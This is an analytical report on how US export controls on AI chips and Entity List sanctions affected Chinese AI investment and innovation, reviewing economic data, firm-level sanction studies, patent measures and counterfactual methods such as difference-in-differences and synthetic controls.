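Property investment fell by about 40% between 2021 and 2025, and local governments' income from land sales fell by more than half. Home prices were still falling at the end of that period. 中国信息报's *2025年12月份70个大中城市商品住宅销售价格变动情况* (2026) shows that existing homes in the largest cities lost 0.9% of their value in December 2025 alone.

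Falling prices made the slump worse. Consumer prices fell 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to 中国信息报 (2025), the statistics bureau's newspaper. By December they were 0.8% higher than a year earlier, but factory prices were still down 1.9% (中国信息报, 2026).

EY's mid-year review says that fixed investment fell 5.7% in the first half of 2026 and that the economy grew 4.7%. But the GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, rose in the second quarter after falling for 12 quarters in a row.

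Most of the fall in Chinese venture funding came before the price war. The research firm Zero2IPO put venture and private-equity investment in China at about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2021, 0.9 trillion in 2022, 0.7 trillion in 2023 and a little over 0.6 trillion in 2024. The economy wasn't the only cause. Washington announced in August 2023 that it would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and many American funds had already pulled back by then. Start-ups were therefore short of capital partly because of American policy, though not because of the chip controls.

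### Why a slump can reduce AI spending

A weak economy affects AI developers mostly through their customers. A factory whose prices are falling puts off buying new software, and shops that sell less buy fewer advertisements. Alibaba and Tencent earn much of their money from online shopping, advertising and games, so a long slump in consumer spending would eventually leave them with less to invest.

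Falling prices also make debt more expensive. If a company borrows at 3% and its selling prices fall by 2% a year, the loan costs it about 5% a year in terms of what it sells. A data centre that would pay for itself if prices were stable may not do so when they are falling, and the company would then postpone it for reasons unrelated to chips.

The economic slowdown hurts venture-funded companies sooner than cash-rich ones. Venture investors need to sell the company or their shares within a few years, which is difficult in a falling market, while Tencent can pay for its servers out of current profits. The slowdown and the price war would therefore both drive start-ups out first, and so would the controls, because start-ups own few data centres. This makes the order in which companies give up almost useless for choosing between the three explanations.

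Total AI investment is more helpful evidence. If the slowdown had been the main influence, AI investment should have weakened too, but it grew rapidly while private investment shrank. EY found the same contrast in infrastructure. Most traditional projects fell behind in the first half of 2026, partly because local governments were slow to issue bonds, but investment in computing networks grew quickly.

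Comparing AI spending with other private investment is a useful correction, but it can exaggerate the growth in AI spending. If a company had kept its AI spending constant in 2025, that spending would still have risen by almost 7% relative to private investment, because private investment fell by 6.4%. An observer should therefore look at the amount spent as well as the ratio.

### Why a slump can increase it

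The Chinese state has its own reason to want more AI investment when the rest of the economy is weak. Property and construction used to provide growth, jobs and tax revenue, and officials need something to replace them. In July, 中国信息报 (2026) carried a Xinhua article that called AI a "new engine" of world economic growth. EY estimates that advanced manufacturing, digital businesses and modern services contributed more than 40% of China's growth in the first half of the year.

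Local governments have a similar motive, even though they have less money. A data centre counts as investment and gives work to builders, much as a block of flats does, so a city with an idle construction industry might want one regardless of the race with the United States.

Shanghai's subsidies target demand. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) lets companies claim back part of what they spend on rented computing power, other companies' models and training data. The supplier must be unrelated to the buyer, so companies can't collect subsidies for paying themselves. The programme covers fields from finance and health care to tourism and advertising. It will make companies use more tokens and rent more chips, but its design suggests that Shanghai is trying to modernise its economy more than to build the world's best model.

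The slump's two effects can offset each other, so total AI spending may not reveal either one. Suppose weak demand leads private companies to cut their planned AI spending from 100 billion yuan to 85 billion, while local governments add 15 billion to create growth. The total would stay the same, but control of 15 billion yuan would shift from companies that choose projects for profit to officials who choose them partly for jobs. The country might then get less useful computing power for the same money.

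### Which way do these causes bias the evidence?

| Cause | Behaviour it can produce | How an observer could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Price war among developers | Start-ups stop training and join larger companies | As discouragement by the controls |
| Cheaper models | Token use rises rapidly | As escalation |
| Boom in agents and coding tools | Flagship prices rise and chips run short | As rationing by the controls |
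| Weak demand and scarce venture capital | Fewer start-ups and postponed data centres | As discouragement |
| Officials' search for growth | Subsidies and new local data centres | As escalation |

Evidence from start-ups in 2024 and 2025 probably makes China look more discouraged than it was. The price war and the lack of venture capital both pushed small developers out, and Western start-ups also left the field even though they faced no export controls. The case that the controls made China give up is weak if it rests mainly on 01.AI and Baichuan.

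Evidence from local governments has the opposite bias. New data centres and computing vouchers would probably exist in some form even if Nvidia could sell China any of its chips, so they should count only as weak signs of a race.

Large companies' spending is more informative because it doesn't depend on venture capital and it rose while China's economy was weak. The slowdown can't explain that increase and probably limited it. The boom in demand for AI can still explain much of it.

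## What do studies of sanctioned Chinese firms find?

The price war, the slump and Beijing's industrial plans affected Chinese companies whether or not Washington had sanctioned them, so economists can remove much of their influence by comparing sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones. The results of such studies differ even in the direction of the effect. Depending on the study, research spending rose by half, rose by less or did not change, and patent applications fell by a tenth or rose by two-fifths.

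Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, although the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. But the growth in spending slowed from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12% a year over the next four years. A comparison is necessary because Huawei's accounts alone can't show whether the sanctions made it spend more or less than it otherwise would have.

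### Difference-in-differences in four numbers

A difference-in-differences study uses unaffected companies to estimate what sanctioned companies would have done without the sanctions. In a hypothetical example, some firms import a product that the United States then restricts, while others import a product that remains unrestricted. The table shows each group's average research spending in millions of yuan.

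| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importers of the restricted product | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Importers of the free product | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The first group's spending rose by 50 million yuan, but it would probably have risen by about 30 million without the rule, because the second group's spending rose by that much with no restriction. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 20 million yuan, or 20% of what the affected firms spent before.

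The method assumes that the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the rule, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups grew by similar amounts in earlier years, and often match each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size and history.

The estimate is also wrong if the rule changes the comparison group's behaviour. Suppose Beijing responded to the rule by subsidising both groups, and the subsidies account for 10 million of the 30 million increase among the importers of the free product. The rule and the subsidies together would then have added 30 million to the first group's spending, but the calculation would still give 20 million.

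### The rule of 2007

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods would serve a military purpose in China. American exporters found it hard to tell which Chinese customers had military ties, and many avoided any sale that might break the rule.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually good comparison group because of how officials drafted this rule. The July 2006 draft covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after public comments and a review. The paper compares firms that had imported any of the 59 remaining products before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the 59. The data run from 2000 to 2013.

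| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
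| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Sanctioned firms replaced only part of what they had bought from the United States with goods from other countries. They did more research, while their sales and capital shrank slightly. The increase in research began within two years and lasted. Private firms account for most of it, though the sample contained too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

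Many firms have no patents or research spending in a given year, and the formula that keeps them in the calculation gives only approximate percentages. For example, total patent applications rose by an estimated 41.3%, less than the rise in either of the two groups of technologies that make up the total, which would be impossible if the percentages were exact. A simpler result is that affected firms became 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any research at all.

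The increase in research spending also depends on which firms are used for comparison. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, that increase was no longer statistically significant, but the increases in patents and inventors still were. In a further test on a much smaller sample, the increase in total patents was no longer significant. Only the increase in patents on controlled technologies remained significant in every test.

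Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly, at least in percentage terms. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361%, from only about two a year for every 100 suppliers to about nine. That amounts to roughly 90 extra applications a year across 1,321 firms. The suppliers' research spending and total patents did not clearly change.

The supplier result may also exaggerate how much the average supplier innovated. Liu and colleagues had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the 2014 supplier network to the earlier years. A supplier that invented a good substitute after 2007 would have been more likely to have these customers in 2014, while one that failed might have lost them. Successful suppliers may therefore be over-represented in the 2014 network.

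### Does the Entity List produce fewer patents or more?

Most studies of recent sanctions concern the Entity List, which names organisations instead of products. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 sanctioned Chinese companies in an international patent database. They compared companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Sanctioned companies filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them.

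Companies that had worked with American inventors before the sanctions account for the whole decline. The others filed slightly more patents than before, mainly because more of them filed any at all. The sanctions reduced joint work with Americans and increased joint work with inventors in Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies. Some of the lost patents may be ones that joint projects would have produced had they continued. The 10% of companies with the strongest patent records in their industries also suffered less.

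Other studies find more patents after listing. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers 2,891 manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023 and finds that sanctioned ones filed about 28% more patent applications. But the share of their applications granted within 18 months fell by nearly four percentage points, compared with an average share of about 9% across all the companies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also finds more patents and more research spending among listed companies between 2017 and 2022, particularly in highly competitive industries.

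Studies of research budgets disagree too. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* that research intensity (research spending relative to company size) rose by 16.58% in the year after listing. They attribute the increase to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. The extra research had little or no benefit for innovation, and some measures got worse.

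Hayakawa and Yang found no significant rise in research spending or research intensity at sanctioned companies. They studied manufacturers and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched sanctioned companies with others of similar productivity, ownership and subsidies. Sanctioned companies' total assets fell by about 6%, while their government subsidies rose by about 23%. The published version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about research.

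They suggest that earlier studies may have found higher research intensity only because the companies shrank. If a company keeps its research budget constant while its assets fall by 6%, its ratio of research spending to assets rises by about 6%. That would explain well under half of a 16.58% increase, but many sanctioned companies' assets may have fallen by much more than 6%.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied 149 sanctioned companies, both private and publicly traded, using data from 2012 to 2024. The three researchers work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. Over the five years after a company was sanctioned, its revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, its total assets 36% lower and its employment 33% lower. With assets down 36%, an unchanged research budget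 would raise research intensity (research spending divided by assets) by 56%, so a company could appear much more committed to research without spending more on it.

The sanctions had no clear effect on the companies' solvency, or ability to meet their debts. But Albertson and colleagues could include only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that failed quickly would be missing. They had enough data for only about one in eight of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list. The study is therefore weak evidence that sanctioned companies rarely fail, though it is good evidence that surviving companies shrank.

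### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the studies examine different restrictions. The 2007 rule cut off particular products, while being put on the Entity List can cut a company off from nearly all American goods and technology and scare away customers and research partners. A firm can redesign a product to work without one component, but if it loses half its revenue, it has less money for research, however badly it wants to catch up.

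| Study | American measure | Years of data | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 military-use rule | 2000–2013 | Importers of products dropped from the draft | More research and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | From 2006 | Companies with similar patent histories | Fewer patents, and less cited ones |
| Hu and colleagues | Entity List | 2013–2022 | Other manufacturers on Chinese exchanges | Higher research intensity, no clear gain in output |
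| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | Companies with similar productivity and subsidies | No clear change in research spending |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Entity List | 2015–2023 | Other manufacturers on Chinese exchanges | More patents, smaller share granted quickly |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2012–2024 | Unsanctioned companies in affected industries | Much smaller companies |

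The findings may also depend on how long after the sanctions each study looks. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that innovation fell at first but companies increased their own research in the long run. Hayakawa and Yang can follow companies only until the year after listing. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because research spending rose quickly after the 2007 rule, and Hu and colleagues found an increase within a year.

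The date of the sanctions is a less convincing explanation, because two studies that included many years before 2018 also found increases in innovation, according to Hayakawa and Yang's review. Later studies might be expected to find more innovation because most listings of Chinese companies came after 2018, when Beijing was more determined to help them.

The studies agree more about the quality of innovation than its quantity. Cao and colleagues found that patents counted for less once adjusted for citations, and *Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that a smaller share won quick approval. Hu and colleagues found that higher research intensity did not produce more innovation. Companies on the Entity List may be trying harder, but there is little sign that they are inventing more of value.

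### Were the sanctioned companies already different?

American officials are more likely to put a Chinese company on the Entity List if it is making rapid progress in radar or chips, and such a company's research was probably growing fast before it was listed. If the comparison group was growing more slowly, a difference-in-differences estimate will include that existing gap in growth as an effect of the sanctions.

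Sanctioned companies already differed from others before they were sanctioned. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive companies and those with larger subsidies were more likely to be added to the list. In Albertson and colleagues' data, the average sanctioned company had revenue of about 700 million yuan before it was sanctioned, roughly five times the average for unsanctioned companies in the same industries.

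This problem is most serious for Hu and colleagues and for *Trading Quality for Quantity?*, which compare sanctioned companies with broad groups of publicly traded ones. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* finds that the two groups' patents moved together before the sanctions, which is reassuring, but acknowledges that it can't rule out hidden differences. Hayakawa and Yang say that Hu and colleagues also found an increase in the amount spent on research, but object that this estimate didn't account for how officials choose companies.

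Matching reduces the selection problem but can't remove it. Cao and colleagues can match companies on their past patents, and Hayakawa and Yang can match them on productivity and subsidies, but neither team can see what American officials knew about a company's military work or unfinished projects. Selection can also make sanctions look more harmful than they were. If officials tend to sanction companies when they are growing fastest, revenue growth might have slowed afterwards anyway, and Albertson and colleagues would count that slowdown as damage from the sanctions.

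Liu and colleagues largely avoid the problem because officials chose products, not companies. Their comparison isn't random either, because officials decided which products to drop based mostly on military usefulness, followed by the value of American exports and whether other countries sold the same thing. Importers of the remaining 59 products may therefore have worked in more military fields, which Beijing was probably more eager to support. Research spending and patents in the two groups followed similar paths before 2007, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole result.

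Tariffs further complicate the Entity List studies because Washington raised them in the same years. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in the American tariffs facing a Chinese company reduced its patent applications by 10.88% and its R&D spending by 9.51%, after controlling for whether it was sanctioned. If sanctioned companies exported more to the United States than the companies they are compared with, some of the harm attributed to the Entity List could come from tariffs. Hayakawa and Yang control for differences between industries, but companies in the same industry can depend on American customers to very different degrees.

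### Beijing's money on both sides

Subsidies make it hard to tell whether the state or the company is increasing its effort. If a company receives 10 million yuan from the government and spends exactly 10 million more on research, the state has paid for the whole increase. Hu and colleagues list subsidies among the causes of higher research intensity and find the largest effect in state-owned companies, so their results fit escalation by the state better than escalation by managers.

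Hayakawa and Yang split sanctioned companies by how strictly American officials reviewed their licence applications. Subsidies rose significantly for companies whose applications officials would normally refuse, while companies that faced case-by-case decisions built up inventories instead. Research spending didn't clearly change in either group. Beijing's subsidies may have sustained research that companies would otherwise have cut, so the sanctions could have discouraged research even though spending didn't clearly change.

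Beijing also supports companies that are not on the list, which affects the comparison group. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that the wider conflict with the United States could have changed research at sanctioned and unsanctioned companies in the same direction, and their method would not detect a shared change.

Evidence suggests that unsanctioned companies also responded to the sanctions, but not all in the same way. In a very preliminary draft, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that companies importing the same goods as sanctioned ones also increased their research and patents, as did Chinese suppliers. A study that includes such companies in its comparison group will underestimate how much innovation the sanctions caused. Cao and colleagues found slightly fewer patents among unsanctioned companies working in the same technologies as sanctioned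 ones. Using those companies for comparison would make the sanctions look less harmful than they were.

Local subsidies are less likely to bias the 2007 study, because Liu and colleagues control for anything that affected all firms in the same county in the same year. National policies that favoured some industries are a greater concern. In 2008, for example, China lowered the tax rate for high-technology firms that met minimum levels of research spending, which gave them a reason to do more research or report more. If importers of controlled goods were more likely to qualify, the tax change would explain part of the 49.1%.

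### What a patent count measures

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) explains that, for many years, various levels of Chinese government paid companies to file patent applications and set filing targets. This gave universities and companies reasons to patent ideas with little commercial value.

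A sanctioned company has an extra reason to do this if it hopes that a long list of patents will win it more state support. The numbers in *Trading Quality for Quantity?* show how misleading the total could then be. Suppose a company files 100 applications a year and the patent office grants 9 of them within 18 months. If it files 28% more applications but the share granted that quickly falls to 5.3%, it receives only about 7 quick grants, a quarter fewer than before.

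Quick approval is also an unreliable measure of quality, because officials give priority to strategic industries and companies choose whether to request a faster examination. The fall in quick grants was concentrated in technologies that industrial policy did not favour and in state-owned companies, so it might partly reflect examiners' priorities. However, sanctioned companies also had a smaller share of their applications granted by June 2025, which supports the view that quality fell.

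The increase in patent applications after the 2007 rule is harder to dismiss as paperwork, because Liu and colleagues found that applications later granted also increased, and Chinese law requires an application to describe something new by world standards. A granted patent can still cover a trivial improvement, however.

Foreign patents are normally a better guide, because they cost more and Chinese subsidies influence them less. China IPR reports that Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention patents in the United States in 2023, about 3% of the number they filed at home. But foreign patents are an unreliable measure for sanctioned firms. A company that can no longer sell much in America has little reason to patent there, so its foreign applications may fall even if its engineers invent as much as before.

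Cao and colleagues use citations, which take years to build up and so are of little use for studying recently sanctioned companies. Citations may also fall because foreign inventors stop following the work of a company they can no longer deal with. Patents across China may also have been changing for other reasons. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* that Chinese patents had become narrower and less innovative over time and drew much less on foreign knowledge.

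Companies keep many important advances secret, particularly in manufacturing. A chipmaker that learns to make an advanced design with older tools has little reason to publish the method, and doing so might prompt new American controls. Patent counts could therefore understate innovation in manufacturing, where Beijing most wants it.

### What carries over to AI chips?

None of these studies measures the effect of the October 2022 chip controls. The controls apply to all of China, so they affect every Chinese company that might want an advanced AI chip, and researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with. Researchers could compare heavy users of AI chips with light users, but these are very different businesses, and the chatbot boom affected them differently in the same months.

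The 2007 rule is also an imperfect guide because firms kept buying some of the controlled goods from other countries. By contrast, AI Frontiers notes that American firms designed most AI chips when the 2022 controls began. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools too. With fewer foreign alternatives, Chinese companies have more reason to develop their own chips but much less help doing so.

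*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which technologies suffer most. It uses cross-border patent applications from 2015 to 2020 to measure the flow of knowledge between the US and China. Friction had no significant overall effect, but it clearly reduced the flow in a limited number of fields. These tended to be fields that relied on basic science, where American strength was concentrated, and where China was not far behind. AI chips fit the first two descriptions better than the third.

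Scale is a more basic difference. A factory that loses access to an American sensor for its machines may be able to make as many substitutes as it needs once its engineers have designed a good one. An AI developer that loses 50,000 chips needs replacements with the same combined computing power, and a good design is not enough while chipmaking capacity and memory are scarce.

More research can partly make up for missing chips, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research turned towards efficiency after 2022. But American developers can use any method that Chinese developers publish and apply it to far more chips.

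The results for suppliers are probably the most relevant. Patents rose among Chinese suppliers after the 2007 rule, and Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in technologies that sanctioned fields draw on. Huawei and China's toolmakers are in a similar position today because customers who once bought foreign products now need Chinese ones.

The findings are less encouraging for companies that use AI chips. Cao and colleagues found the greatest harm where Chinese companies had worked with Americans. The company that can't buy hardware is also not always the one that gains from developing a replacement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. That may be true of AI chips, but a delay of several years would matter because AI developers replace their models every few months.

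### From companies to the country

Even a perfect estimate for companies would not show whether China as a whole was trying harder. Suppose that sanctioned and unsanctioned companies each employ 1,000 engineers in total, and the sanctioned ones then hire 100 from the others. One group gains 100 and the other loses 100, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 200 engineers, or 20%, even though the number of engineers in the country hasn't changed.

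Something like this may explain part of the 30.4% increase in active inventors after the 2007 rule, although Liu and colleagues also found more research spending, which would be harder to explain by engineers changing jobs. The comparison can also miss a real increase. If Beijing doubled research funding for every company in response to the controls, both groups would grow equally and the estimated effect would be zero. So neither Hayakawa and Yang's result nor the 49.1% increase found by Liu and colleagues can establish whether there is a national race.

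A company that funds research to replace a lost import may only be trying to get back to where it was, which is a response to rationing. It might drop the project if the foreign product became available again. Liu and colleagues found that patents on unrelated technologies also rose, by 41.6%, which replacing lost goods doesn't easily explain. These firms seem to have become more innovative in general, but they were importers adjusting to a 2007 licensing rule, years before anyone saw AI chips as something to race for.

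## What would China have done without the controls?

The United States announced its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Companies worldwide then rushed to buy AI chips. Chinese companies would probably have done the same even without the controls, so the growth in their spending since 2022 is not in itself evidence of escalation.

The October export controls and the release of ChatGPT both fell in the last quarter of 2022, so quarterly accounts can't separate their effects. Before ChatGPT, few Chinese companies wanted tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, so the controls mostly blocked purchases that few had yet planned. When the AI boom raised demand, the controls caused a serious shortage. A calculation that removed everything due to the boom would therefore also remove much of the effect of the controls.

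To measure the controls' effect, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what China would have done without them. Because the 2022 controls cover the whole country, the comparison has to come from another time, another country or another industry.

### Which comparison comes closest?

Comparing China with its own past is the easiest approach, but one of the least reliable. Tencent's capital expenditure fell from about 33 billion yuan in 2021 to 18 billion in 2022. Someone extending that trend would have predicted 3 billion for 2023, and might have attributed the other 21 billion Tencent spent that year to the controls. Past trends work better for chipmaking, which ChatGPT affected less, and an early-2021 forecast of China's self-sufficiency in chips proved nearly right. But the United States had already cut off Huawei by then, so even that forecast doesn't show what China would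 have done without American pressure.

American companies went through the same boom without being subject to the controls, and the largest of them planned to raise their investment in 2026 about as fast as Alibaba. This suggests that the controls hardly changed how fast Chinese spending grew, but the comparison is imperfect because the controls also left more hardware for American companies to buy.

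Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that the advanced chipmaking tools China could no longer buy went to factories in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. ASML's finance chief told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from worldwide demand for chips, wherever the factories are. Similarly, whenever Nvidia sells all the AI chips it can make, those China can't buy go to customers elsewhere.

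Suppose that without the controls, China would have bought 20 of every 100 chips and American companies 60, and that the controls moved 10 of those chips from China to the United States. China would have lost 10 chips, but the gap between the two countries would have widened by 20. Using the change in that gap to measure the effect on China would therefore give twice the true figure.

Europe, Japan and South Korea seem to offer a more promising, though imperfect, comparison. They were also behind the United States when ChatGPT appeared, and their companies could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford. If being behind is enough to make a country ease off, they should have done so. However, a European company has less need than a Chinese one to build a leading model, because it can use OpenAI's. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls,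 identifies Beijing's censorship and data rules as the main barrier to foreign AI in China. Chinese developers would therefore have had a protected home market even without the controls, which European developers did not have.

The controls affected these countries too. Klement's *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (2026) draws on a European Commission study to argue that American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% and that other countries made the sales instead. Washington also planned to restrict much of the rest of the world. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it was due to take effect that May, but buyers had four months to plan around it.

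The remaining option is to compare AI and chips with other Chinese industries. China came to dominate both solar cells and the equipment that makes them, and Allen points out that Washington applied no export controls to that equipment. Electric cars followed a similar path with help from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory gets more than 95% of its parts from within China. The supply chain Tesla helped build now also serves its Chinese competitors. So a Chinese industry can grow rapidly and replace foreign products without an embargo.

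Solar panels and electric cars are well-known successes, but a fair comparison would include disappointments such as the chip industry. It had years of state funding and, at first, access to most foreign chips and tools, yet the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) describes its early results as unimpressive. Allen attributes the difference between solar cells and chips to complexity. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, is a domestic leader in equipment for both, but chipmaking equipment is much harder to build. Solar power's success therefore shows that state support can be enough in some industries, but not that it would have been enough in chips.

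### A synthetic China

Economists often study a policy that affects one state or country with no close match. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains how to build a synthetic match from several others. The researcher assigns weights to the unaffected countries, none negative and together adding up to 100%, so that their weighted average closely resembles the affected country before the policy. The estimated effect is the difference between the affected country and that average after the policy.

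Abadie and colleagues used this method to study California's 1988 tobacco programme and the effect of reunification on West Germany's economy. They compared California with a combination of other American states, and West Germany with a combination of other rich countries. The method works for a single country, but small effects are then hard to detect. A property slump or a hit chatbot in China can look like an effect of the chip controls, whereas such unrelated events would largely cancel out if 50 countries had faced them.

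A more serious problem is that no country closely matches China. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so a synthetic China with China's level of AI investment must include the United States, the only country that invested more. Suppose that before the controls China invested 100 units in AI, the United States 400 and Japan 25. A mix of 20% United States and 80% Japan matches China's 100 units, but 80 of them come from the United States.

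Now suppose that American investment rises to 1,600 and Japanese investment to 50, which puts the synthetic China at 360. If the real China reaches 300, the controls seem to have reduced its investment by 60. But if American investment would have been only 1,200 without the chips that the controls freed up, the synthetic China should be at 280, and the controls raised Chinese investment by 20. The method assumes that the policy did not affect the comparison countries, and in this example a moderate error in that assumption reverses the result.

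Researchers could compare growth rates, or investment as a share of GDP, so that China's size no longer stood out. Abadie recommends such adjustments when a country is an outlier. Even with them, a mix of the United States and Japan wouldn't resemble an economy with state-directed banks, a closed internet and rivals in Washington trying to hold it back.

Early purchases by companies that expected the controls also distort the period before the policy. The usual remedy is to move the starting date back to before anyone expected the policy, which for China means before the United States cut off ZTE in April 2018. The mix would then have to match China on the AI of the 2010s, when companies mostly wanted to recognise faces and recommend videos. A good match on those uses would be little help in predicting how much each country would later spend on chatbots. Abadie advises against using the ordinary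 method when no mix gives a credible match, and none does for China.

### An effect with an unknown sign

Even without a good comparison, a researcher can estimate a range. Suppose an index of Chinese AI effort rose from 100 in 2022 to 300 in 2026, and that without the controls it would have reached between 250 and 450. It might have reached only 250 if China had felt no urgency and kept relying on American suppliers. It might have reached 450 if access to all the Nvidia chips they wanted had let Chinese companies grow as fast as American ones.

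The effect of the controls is the actual figure, 300, minus what it would have been without them. If China would have reached 250, the controls added 50. If it would have reached 450, they reduced the figure by 150. Effort tripled in both cases, so the tripling alone doesn't show whether the controls raised or lowered it. The midpoint of the range, a loss of 50, isn't a best estimate, because nothing in the example makes the middle more likely than the ends.

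To find the sign of the effect, we only need to know whether China would have ended up above or below 300 without the controls, and we have useful evidence of this for some measures. Chinese companies have paid premiums for Nvidia servers, which suggests that they would have run more chips without the controls, unless the controls themselves created much of the demand. The controls have therefore probably reduced the number of chips in use.

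The controls' effect on China's spending is harder to judge, because in Tullock's contest model a slightly stronger desire to win is enough to cancel out the effect of higher costs. The controls may plausibly have increased work on designing Chinese AI chips, since Nvidia would have kept more of its Chinese customers without them.

### When rivals move together

Even if Chinese and American spending rose in step, neither country would necessarily be reacting to the other. The same question arises with pharmaceutical companies, which economists have long used as the textbook example of a patent race, in which each company must spend more because its rival does. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether this was true in *Racing To Invest?*.

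Ten large drug companies gave Cockburn and Henderson confidential figures, covering more than 17 years, on their spending on particular lines of research, such as one class of blood-pressure drug. If the companies were racing, one company's spending in a field should have risen with its rivals' spending in that field. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak link, and it did not hold up once they accounted for new scientific opportunities. The companies' spending did not rise and fall together from year to year either.

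In *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999), a later account of the study, Cockburn explains the reasoning with the Klondike gold rush. News of gold sends everyone to the Yukon, and each nugget one miner finds leaves fewer for the rest. To detect the scientific equivalent of a gold strike, the two economists looked at the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year. The best predictor of a company's spending was what it had spent the year before.

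One company's discoveries didn't seem to leave fewer for its rivals to make. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself, probably because it learned from their discoveries. Chinese developers also learn from American models, through published research and distillation, so an American breakthrough can make Chinese research more worthwhile even if nobody in China cares about winning.

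ChatGPT revealed the same opportunity to companies everywhere at once. Alibaba and Microsoft could both have invested more because customers wanted AI, without either reacting to the other. Cockburn and Henderson could separate rivalry from shared opportunity because they had many fields of drug research to compare. A discovery about blood pressure, for example, gives companies a reason to spend more on heart drugs but not on antidepressants. That comparison isn't possible with only two countries and one shock that affected both.

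Cockburn and Henderson say their drug study can't rule out that companies respond strategically to their rivals, because theory allows so many different patterns. Cockburn gives the example of a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent. The leader can look over his shoulder and speed up when necessary, so the sensible follower gives up. The two runners' efforts would then show little connection, even though the follower quit because of the leader. A weak link between Chinese and American spending would be just as ambiguous. Drug research also offers many separate prizes, and if AI offers only a few, rivals may watch each other more closely.

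### Did the controls backfire?

American analysts who argue about the controls mostly agree on what China has done since 2022 but disagree about what it would have done without them. One group assumes that Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and left Huawei with few customers, in which case the controls accelerated China's chip industry. The other assumes that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency just as hard and with better foreign tools, in which case the controls slowed the industry.

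Both views predate the evidence. ChinaFile published *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the controls. The same month, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which assumed that denying China technology would help.

The Stimson Center, like some CSIS authors, argues that the controls accelerated China's chip industry by giving its chipmakers the willing customers they had lacked. It also credits American controls with focusing Xi Jinping's attention on the industry and its corruption. But the corruption investigations it mentions took place in the summer of 2022, before the October controls, so they could at most have been a reaction to earlier measures, such as those against Huawei.

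ITIF, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, relies heavily on the example of Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan in 2019. After the American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making the 910B, which ITIF calls a slight improvement. This seems more like a delay than an acceleration. Nvidia released the A100 and the H100 in those three years, and Huawei would presumably have had better chips sooner if it could have stayed with TSMC.

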